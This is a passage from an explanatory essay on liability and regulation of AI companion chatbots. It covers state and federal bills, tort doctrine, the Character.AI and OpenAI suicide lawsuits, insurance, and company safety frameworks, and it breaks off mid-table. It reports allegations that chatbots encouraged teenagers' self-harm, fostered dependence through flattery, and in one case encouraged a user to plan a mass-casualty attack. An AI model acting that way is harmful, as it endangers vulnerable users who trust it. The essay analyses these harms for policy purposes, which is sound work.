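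The limits on private suits are the best evidence that fear of liability influences legislation. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their key products from such laws. A company that expects chatbot rules anyway has good reason to help write them and to care about who can sue. By contrast, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported in April that 25 states were considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil suits if they failed to protect chatbot users.

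The industry has reasons beyond self-interest for wanting a single enforcer. TechNet, a trade group, told California legislators that private suits would punish trivial mistakes, such as a late reminder, and would often end in confidential settlements from which other companies would learn nothing. An attorney general could give consistent guidance. But Jai Jaisimha, who cofounded the Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 243, told Transformer that many attorneys general lack the staff and money to enforce these laws.

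For a serious injury, a private right of action may matter less than either side suggests. Ben's parents can already sue for negligence, and most of these laws do not appear to take that claim away. A private right of action helps most when a company ignores the rules but nobody has suffered enough to make an ordinary lawsuit worthwhile, which is also when a busy attorney general is least likely to act.

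### How a broken statute helps the next plaintiff

Statutes inspired by lawsuits can also make later lawsuits easier to win. If a safety statute required a precaution, the plaintiff can cite it instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done.

The New York case *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) shows how this works. A man was driving a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute when a car hit it and killed him. The state's highest court held that leaving the lights off was negligence per se (negligence in itself), so the jury could not excuse it as a minor lapse. In some states, violating a statute settles the question of carelessness, while in others the jury may treat it as one piece of evidence.

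California takes a middle position. Its Evidence Code requires the jury to presume that a defendant who violated a statute was careless if the violation caused the injury, the injury was of a kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the injured person belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

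Suppose Ben lived in California in 2026 and Larkspur had no crisis protocol. Without SB 243, his parents would need experts to testify about what a crisis detector costs, how well it works and whether other companies use one. The law would let them start by showing that Larkspur had no protocol. They would still have to prove causation, and Larkspur would argue that a protocol designed to detect talk of suicide would have missed a boy talking about his weight.

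Larkspur would also argue that SB 243 was not meant to prevent Ben's kind of injury. The classic precedent is the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), in which a storm washed sheep off the deck of a ship. The shipowner had broken a rule requiring pens, which would have saved the sheep. But the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading, so the owner of the sheep lost. Ben's parents would answer that starving yourself is self-harm, which SB 243 covers, and they might well win that argument. Carl's neighbor would have a much harder time, since nothing in SB 243 concerns violence against other people.

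Garcia also claimed negligence per se, but had to rely on a Florida law against soliciting children for sex online, which legislators had written with human offenders in mind. A family suing over similar facts in California can now cite a statute about companion chatbots.

Obeying the statute doesn't protect a company in the same way. Courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum, and SB 243 expressly leaves a company's other legal duties in place. Larkspur could send every reminder on time and still lose if a jury decided that a careful company would have done more. Its lawyers would certainly tell the jury about the reminders, though, and that would probably help its case with some jurors.

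Legislators can prevent plaintiffs from using a statute this way. California's consumer privacy law, for example, allows private suits over certain data breaches but bars people from using its other rules as the basis for a private claim under any other law. A chatbot statute with such a clause would help injured families much less than one that left enforcement to the attorney general without adding that bar.

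### Congress and the two Hawley bills

Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on September 29, 2025, thirteen days after the parents testified. The bill follows the plaintiffs' legal theories much more closely than SB 243 does. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. That would settle, for AI, the question that divided Judges Conway and Kuhl.

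The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that the law would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, if the plaintiff sued afterwards. The law firm thinks this may be unfair to companies. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted.

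The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says chatbots contributed to the deaths of multiple teenagers. No court had found this when the sponsors wrote it, so the summary treats allegations as facts. Legislators don't have to wait for a verdict, but this means they can regulate based on an account that a trial would have shown to be more complicated.

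The AI LEAD Act was still in committee in late August 2026, and there is no sign that it had advanced by early December.

Hawley's other bill, the GUARD Act, went further. He introduced it in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification and make all chatbots tell users they are not human. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots solicited minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups found the bill's language too broad. The full Senate does not appear to have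 voted on it.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which would give parents more control over how their children use chatbots instead of banning companions. In June the House passed its own package on children's online safety. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called that package "toothless". Unanimous committee votes are therefore weak evidence that Congress will pass anything, because members who agree that something must be done still disagree about what. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

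Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (March 2026) suggested that the lawsuits could push Congress to set federal standards before states passed their own. By December, states had passed many such standards, while Congress had not yet finished any.

### Do these laws only fit the last case?

Critics of reactive laws warn that a legislature will copy the details of one tragedy and fail to prevent the next, and SB 243 is open to this criticism. If Ben used Larkspur's chatbot for an hour every evening, he would never see a three-hour reminder, and he might never say anything that looked like talk of suicide. Newer lawsuits already involve other kinds of harm. In one described by Axios, a father alleged that Google's Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. SB 243 would require a response only to the suicidal part of those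 conversations.

SB 243 does even less about emotional dependence, which the families suing OpenAI blame on features such as flattery and memory. Legislators took out the rule against encouraging more use, which was the closest the bill came to addressing dependence.

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that many chatbot bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose recommends targeted safeguards against documented harms. These would keep the rules narrow and place less burden on people who use chatbots safely, but a law limited to documented harms will almost certainly not cover the next kind of harm to emerge.

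California legislators also passed a broader bill in 2025, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. That standard could have covered harms nobody had yet sued over. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. The worry was reasonable, because a company can hardly prove that a chatbot will never say something harmful.

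The best reply to the critics is that legislatures can amend a narrow law. Georgia and Washington included eating disorders in their crisis protocols, which would have helped Ben, and Connecticut and Rhode Island included threats to others. In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). By late August the governor had not signed it. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Newsom signed further laws in September, including limits on children's chatbot sessions.

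Another of Padilla's bills, SB 1119, would bring back the independent audits that legislators had removed from SB 243. Companies would also have to assess risks to children every year (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A company can assess these risks before anyone has been hurt, so this requirement is less tied to Sewell's case than a rule about suicide hotlines.

Amendments depend on legislators staying interested, however. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which opposed Hawaii's bill as too weak, told Transformer that a weak law lets legislators "feel like they did their job". California's legislators haven't lost interest so far, and may even be moving too quickly to learn from their own laws. Within a week of SB 243 taking effect, Padilla introduced a bill to strengthen it, and industry groups objected that there hadn't been time to see how the original worked, according to the California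 Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

The first yearly reports under SB 243 will show how many times each company referred users to crisis services, but they may not reveal much about whether its chatbot helps or harms those users. If Larkspur's number doubled, its chatbot might be reaching more people in danger, or it might be upsetting more users.

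## What the threat of liability deters, and what it misses

Under SB 243, every companion chatbot company must send the same reminders, whether or not they protect anyone. Liability instead leaves the choice of precautions to the company and makes it pay if people get hurt. In theory, a company that expects to pay for injuries will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and may find one that no legislator would have thought of. Whether this happens depends largely on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for.

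### When lawsuits work better than rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the best-known comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He judged them by four tests.

A company usually understands the risks of its own product better than officials do. This favors liability over regulation, because liability lets the company decide how careful to be. Administrative cost also tends to favor liability, at least where injuries are rare. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they happen only after an injury, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones.

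The other two tests favor regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. It may also avoid being sued because the victims don't know what hurt them, can't prove it, or have each lost too little to hire a lawyer.

Shavell concluded that the choices societies had made between liability and regulation were broadly sensible. But a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that neither approach alone gets the level of risk right. The regulator knows too little about each company, and companies give too little weight to damages they may never have to pay, so using both approaches is generally better.

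### How a sensible precaution stops paying

Suppose Larkspur is about to release an update that makes its chatbot more affectionate. The update has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring 20 users, at a cost of $5 million each, or $100 million in total. A month of extra testing would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 5 percent. The testing is worth doing because it would prevent an average of $5 million in harm.

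Assume for now that Larkspur is strictly liable, so it owes damages for these injuries even if it was careful.

| Larkspur's situation (invented numbers) | Expected damages without testing | Expected damages with testing | Saving from testing | Does $3 million of testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| It can pay only $40 million | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | No |
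| Half the victims never sue | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No |

Larkspur's managers could decide to skip the test simply because it costs the company more than it saves, even if they aren't unusually callous. In this example, that happens once Larkspur expects to pay for less than 60 percent of the harm.

A law requiring a month of testing would solve the problem for Larkspur. It would be wasteful for a small rival whose update could injure at most two people, because the same $3 million would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm. A regulator who can't tell the two companies apart will require too much testing from the rival or too little from Larkspur.

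### Did the lawsuits change the chatbots?

Both Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after families sued.

| Date | Change | Lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces new safety features | Megan Garcia sues the same day | Press coverage of Sewell Setzer's death |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls, then launches them | Adam Raine's parents had sued on August 26 | A Senate hearing, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots and the passage of SB 243 |
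| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 | Garcia had sued a year earlier, and other families had followed | Governor Newsom had signed SB 243 two weeks earlier, and senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors |

Character.AI's announcement on the day Garcia sued is weak evidence that her suit prompted the new safety features. They would have taken more than a day to design and build, so the company must have started work before she filed. Its lawyers may have known that a suit was coming, or the company may have already planned the features and chosen that day to announce them. OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued, which suggests that the suit at least affected the timing.

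The limit on teenagers was a much larger sacrifice because it removed the app's main feature for part of its audience. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked it to regulatory pressure as well as the lawsuits. By then, Character.AI had known about Garcia's allegations for a year, and Judge Conway had let most of her claims proceed five months earlier. If Garcia's suit alone had been enough to prompt the limit, the company would probably have acted sooner. Fortune (2026) noted that the company's changes might also protect it from further legal action.

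The limit took effect on November 24, 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General noted in a complaint against the company that the limit was not a complete ban. Teenagers could still make one-time stories and videos. The company changed the app again in 2026, adding new filters and age checks and switching to a different set of AI models. 404 Media attributed those changes to poor economics and increased regulation, so they can't be credited to the lawsuits alone either.

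Changes after a suit also differ from the deterrence in Shavell's model, where the threat of liability leads a company to take precautions before anyone gets hurt. By that standard, the threat seems to have failed at Character.AI. Google employees had allegedly warned of this kind of harm before the app existed, and the founders released it anyway.

One likely reason is that in 2022 nobody knew whether a court would hold a company liable for what a chatbot wrote. If Larkspur had thought there was only a 20 percent chance that courts would accept such claims, it would have cut its estimate of future damages by 80 percent, and the test in the table would have cost more than it saved, even if Larkspur was rich. Liability therefore gives the least protection to the first people a new technology hurts, and protects later users more because the earlier lawsuits have made the threat more believable.

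On the other hand, successful deterrence is hard to see, because a company that shelves a dangerous product for fear of lawsuits doesn't usually announce it. That fear may, for instance, have been one of Google's unstated reasons for holding back its chatbot in 2021. The public record therefore probably makes liability look less effective than it is.

### Can a family use the improvements as evidence?

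Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence may limit the evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It bars plaintiffs from using an improvement made after the harm to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. They can still use it for other purposes. For example, if a company claimed that parental controls were impossible, a family could show that the company introduced them a month after being sued.

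A family whose child was harmed on Character.AI in 2025 could also show the jury the safety measures the company had added in October 2024, before the injury, and argue that they were not enough.

California gives companies less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury in a strict liability case hear about the switch. It thought a mass producer would improve a dangerous product anyway, because refusing would invite many more lawsuits. The Raines could try to use OpenAI's parental controls in the same way, but only for a strict liability claim. Whether they succeed may depend on whether a California court treats ChatGPT as a product.

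### What other companies learn from a settlement

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The terms are largely secret. Character.AI and Google know what their conduct cost them, but Larkspur can't tell whether the families received $200,000 each or $20 million. Larkspur and any insurer deciding what to charge it have to guess at the damages it might owe. A settlement can also keep internal documents secret that might have helped other companies recognize the same mistakes in their own products.

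A confidential settlement has some benefits for families, who may not want strangers reading their child's messages and who get paid without years of appeals. But a public agreement like Meta's with the states is much more useful to the rest of the industry, because competitors can read what Meta has to change.

AI companies may be increasingly likely to be sued over the most serious harms. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, predicts that cases will keep coming, partly because many law firms are building practices around AI and suicide and advertising for clients. American injury lawyers usually take a share of what they win, so a case over a death is worth taking, but one over a smaller harm, such as a student's lost sleep, is not.

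### When nobody can say what caused the harm

Suppose that in a typical year, 10 out of every 100,000 lonely teenagers who don't use Larkspur's chatbot end up in hospital after hurting themselves. Among those who use it, the number is 15. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot is responsible for about five of the 15 cases, but nobody knows which five.

Each family has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the injury. With no better evidence than these numbers, the chance that it caused any given injury is one in three, so all 15 families lose and Larkspur pays nothing. If there were 25 injuries among users instead of 15, the chance would be 60 percent. All 25 families could then win, and Larkspur would pay for ten injuries it had not caused.

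Courts could instead award each family a share of its losses equal to the probability that the chatbot was responsible. In the original example, 15 families would each receive a third of their losses, and Larkspur would pay for the equivalent of five injuries. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) covers the arguments for both this rule and the usual all-or-nothing one. Proportional awards give the company the right incentive, but they compensate some people it never hurt and underpay the rest. They also require a reliable estimate of how much the chatbot raises the risk, which would take a large study.

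A family suing over a chatbot often has a transcript of what it told their child on the last night of the child's life, which can be much more persuasive than the statistics used in, for example, pollution lawsuits. Such a transcript may also help the company, and OpenAI is relying on Adam Raine's in its defense.

### Several companies and one injury

Many chatbot apps run on a model that another company built. If Larkspur rented its model from a large developer, Larkspur could say the model was faulty, and the developer could blame Larkspur's instructions to it. Suppose Larkspur is bankrupt, and a jury awards Ben's family $5 million, putting 80 percent of the fault on Larkspur and 20 percent on the developer.

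In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the family receives $1 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all $5 million from the developer, which can then try to recover Larkspur's share. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and grief. When a teenager dies, most of the damages are likely to be noneconomic.

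Jurors may also want to blame the AI itself, which can't pay anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where people shift that blame when they can't assign it to the AI. In the study, 199 Americans recruited online each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

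Thirty-six percent of the participants put some blame on the AI system in at least one accident, and they did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers. When the system was taken off the list, in 71 of those 97 cases (73 percent) they did not move all of its share to the company, and gave more of the blame to the victim or the user. One participant first gave the victim 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. Without the system, the same person gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45.

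The 73 percent figure assumes that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee, so it also counts participants who merely scaled up the three remaining shares of blame in proportion after the AI system was removed from the list. When the researchers allowed for that, extra blame fell on the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. This is probably the fairer figure, but some of that shift may just be second thoughts, since the study had no group that repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. Participants also judged alone, from short descriptions, while real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another.

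In the weight-loss case, participants put an average of 64 percent of the blame on the victim, who had a kidney condition and ignored advice to see a doctor. That result would worry Ben's parents, though a jury would probably be more forgiving of a fifteen-year-old.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help when the blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. Critics might object that jurors would find a blameless rich company slightly at fault so that the victim could collect. In the last part of the study, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault across a threshold makes a large difference to the money. They moved a finding across that threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131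 in a comparison group. However, participants weren't told which parties could afford to pay, so they had less reason to distort their findings than a jury facing a bankrupt startup and a technology giant.

Joint liability would give large developers a good reason to check what their customers build, but also a reason to turn small customers away. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint liability could slow innovation by smaller companies.

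### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, worth $1 billion on paper in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. At the time, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems look like the largest of the three. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing a declaration by Adams, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded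 $5.3 million in a month. It would have been in trouble even if nobody had sued. Other AI companies also lose money, but they have been able to raise more. The lawsuits may have made that harder for Character.AI, though the filings don't appear to separate their cost from everything else.

More families had sued by June 2026, according to Levine's *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company, although plaintiffs can usually continue against other defendants, such as Google. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not inherit lawsuits over events before the sale. The families would have to seek payment from the sale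 proceeds or from any insurance that covers their claims.

That may not be much. The winning bid for the app was just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the app bid at $24.7 million. The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

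In a bankruptcy, families with unpaid claims normally get paid after secured lenders and the lawyers handling the case, and they share what remains with other ordinary creditors. If $30 million remained for $150 million in claims, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million judgment would get $1 million. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits.

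Character.AI's history only partly fits Shavell's warning about companies that can't pay. As a startup runs out of money, the threat of a large verdict deters its owners less, because they can't lose more than they have invested. Yet Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats while it was losing millions of dollars a month. It may have hoped to survive, and new laws were pushing it toward such restrictions. State officials also have some influence over the company's sale. Dozens of attorneys general asked the court to make sure that any buyer addressed child safety and privacy, and the company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18.

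### Insurance

If the law made Larkspur buy insurance for the full $100 million, injured users would get paid even if the company failed. Insurance could also restore Larkspur's reason to test. A fair premium, before the insurer's own costs, would be $10 million without testing and $5 million with it, so a $3 million test would cut the premium by $5 million.

This works only if the insurer can check whether Larkspur ran the test properly. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and Larkspur will have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer now pays for the injuries. Secret settlements also hide the claims data that insurers need to set prices.

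Insurers may also refuse to cover enough of the risk. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautioned investors about the limits of its insurance. Companies that sell shares routinely disclose such risks, partly because investors can sue if a company omits a serious one, so the caution doesn't show that Anthropic expected a ruinous claim. But if even one of the largest developers has limited insurance, a startup might be unable to obey a law requiring full coverage.

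The United States has handled a similar problem with nuclear power since 1957. Plant operators must carry insurance, and Congress capped what they can owe after an accident. The cap made the industry insurable but weakened its financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would spare Ben's parents from having to prove carelessness. It would also make Larkspur think harder about whether to release the affectionate update at all, because the company would have to pay even for injuries that no test could have prevented. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and companies liable for the same damage can be jointly liable for it. No American state has adopted a strict liability rule specifically for AI.

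Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of companies that can't pay, and it may make it worse. In the example, Larkspur had $40 million and skipped the $3 million test because testing would reduce its expected damages only from $4 million to $2 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that ran the test would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. Testing would then save Larkspur the whole $4 million, so it would run the test. This assumes that a court would reliably recognize reasonable care, which may be optimistic for a product as new as a companion chatbot.

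### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can make up for victims who don't sue by raising the damages for those who do. If only half of Larkspur's victims sue, doubling each award makes the company's expected bill equal to the full harm. Doubling doesn't help if the company already can't pay the original awards.

No company could pay for a catastrophe, and there might be no working court left to sue in. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when a similar failure causes some smaller harm. Suppose a careless release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company worth $10 billion would treat it as only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If the same carelessness also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a $2 million accident, a court could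 add $1 billion in punitive damages when that accident happened. Being careful would then save the company $100 million in expected punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

Weil's proposal is an ingenious answer to the hardest part of Shavell's problem, because the company pays while it still exists and before the disaster. But the award in this example is 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would need a change in the law. A jury would have to quantify the risk of a disaster that had never happened, and an error by a factor of ten would change the award by $900 million or more. The proposal also wouldn't cover a near miss that hurt nobody, because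 there would be no plaintiff.

Smaller companies might not survive such an award, so Weil also favors compulsory insurance, as well as strict liability for the most dangerous AI systems.

### Is existing tort law enough?

A fair amount of recent evidence supports Dickinson's preference for letting judges extend general rules over having legislators guess. Garcia's suit survived a motion to dismiss without any statute on chatbots, law firms are looking for more clients, and both companies in the table of changes made their products safer within weeks or months of a new suit. OpenAI and Google can also pay very large awards.

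Liability that is too strong can also do harm. If Larkspur's chatbot persuaded ten teenagers to see a doctor and put five in hospital, Larkspur would have to pay for the five under strict liability but would receive nothing for helping the ten. It might respond by shutting out every teenager who mentioned feeling low, including those it could have helped. Nobody knows how often chatbots help in this way, because the teenagers they help have no reason to sue.

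Existing tort law is therefore a reasonable tool for an injury like Ben's, if the company is solvent and the family has the transcripts. It works poorly for small harms spread over millions of users, or for companies with few assets left to lose. It is weakest against a catastrophe, because even the largest developer would be as unable to pay as Larkspur.

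## Rules made before the harm, and how they have fared

A rule that applies before a product goes on sale works even if the company could never pay for a disaster, which makes such rules attractive for the harms that liability handles worst. But a regulator who acts early has less evidence and will sometimes hold back a product that would have hurt nobody.

| | Reactive rule | Anticipatory rule |
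|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An injury or other harm | A forecast, a test result or a capability |
| What evidence it needs | What happened, and what caused it | How likely the harm is, and how bad it could be |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Usually the injured person or the state | Often the company, which must show that its product is safe enough |
| Who pays for errors | People who get hurt before anyone acts | The company, and people who go without a useful product |
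| How people discover errors | Victims and their families complain and sue | Slowly if at all, because nobody knows whom the missing product would have helped |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever has to prove something will then usually fail. Nobody had studied how Larkspur's chatbot affected teenagers who were worried about their weight. Larkspur could therefore keep selling it if the state had to prove it dangerous before banning it, but not if the company first had to prove it safe.

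Many laws react to past harm and also set rules in advance. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, Senator Padilla's second companion chatbot bill, that month. The bill, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, is plainly a reaction to his death. But it also requires outside child safety audits, even for companies whose chatbots have never hurt anyone.

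### Thalidomide

Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response to the sulfanilamide poisonings, and two decades later it helped protect Americans from a drug that did not exist when the law passed.

In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA. As a graduate student, Kelsey had helped study the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was thin and asked for more. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some patients taking thalidomide had developed nerve damage. She then asked Merrell whether the drug was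 safe during pregnancy.

Merrell had no good answer. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing limbs or other defects. The FDA counted 17 such children in the United States, where the law had allowed Merrell to give the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on their patients before approval.

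Kelsey first asked for more evidence before she suspected birth defects. She could do this because the law made Merrell show that the drug was safe. A law that only banned the poisons known in 1938 would not have stopped thalidomide.

The law deserves only part of the credit. Canada also required companies to submit safety evidence before they sold a new drug, but its officials let thalidomide onto the market in 1961, and more than a hundred Canadian children were born with defects. Kelsey's persistence also made a large difference, as did the months of delay, which gave doctors abroad time to discover the harm.

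The near miss led to another reactive law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his reform bill was in trouble when newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it that October. As in 1938, a drug disaster had saved a bill written mainly for other reasons. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because 60 days had passed. Thalidomide would have easily passed the new effectiveness test, since it worked well as a sedative.

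### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the twelve years up to 1962, but only about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He compared the net cost to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all American spending on medicines. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs had reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay people came to call the drug lag.

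Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries with different laws. Some of the missing drugs were probably slight variations on existing ones. Peltzman had also assumed that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work, and that useless drugs had therefore cost patients little. But when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30 percent of the products ineffective, and many had been on sale for years.

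A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed the first of these objections by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved what each research dollar produced. That is a large drop, though smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

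Some of the delay also came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster even though companies still had to prove the same things. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients at least 140,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that turned out to be dangerous and left the market.

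Peltzman was therefore probably right that pre-market approval delayed useful drugs, and right that most people overlook the harm this does. Newspapers report on a child born without arms, but it is hard to tell which heart patients died because a drug was delayed. However, his figures concern the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added in 1962, so they provide little evidence against the older safety requirement that stopped thalidomide.

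### How AI companies set rules for themselves

The companion chatbot laws followed deaths, as the drug laws did, but most rules on catastrophic risks from AI did not. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A month later, in a statement for a British summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) said it was developing a similar policy, and it released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are safety frameworks, meaning here a developer's own policy. No AI system had caused a catastrophe, and the companies were relying on forecasts, such as that a future model might help someone make a biological weapon.

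These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra precautions once a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High" in an area such as hacking or biology, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

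A model at the Critical level for hacking can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's staff test for this, and an internal group of senior staff then recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

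A capability threshold solves part of the Collingridge problem, because the company can act on a test result before anyone is harmed. It also adapts better than a legal threshold based on computing power. Computing power is a crude measure, but a regulator can calculate it before anyone trains the model.

The weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the threshold, runs the test, decides what to do about the result, and can later change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its original promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, reasoning that stopping alone might achieve little if others carried on. One would expect both changes from companies that fear losing to a less careful competitor.

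### How the early laws have fared

Legislatures also acted before any AI catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus that developers of the most powerful models should write and publish safety frameworks. But several early laws lost important provisions before or after they passed.

| Law | What it was meant to require | What changed | Status in early December 2026 |
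|---|---|---|---|
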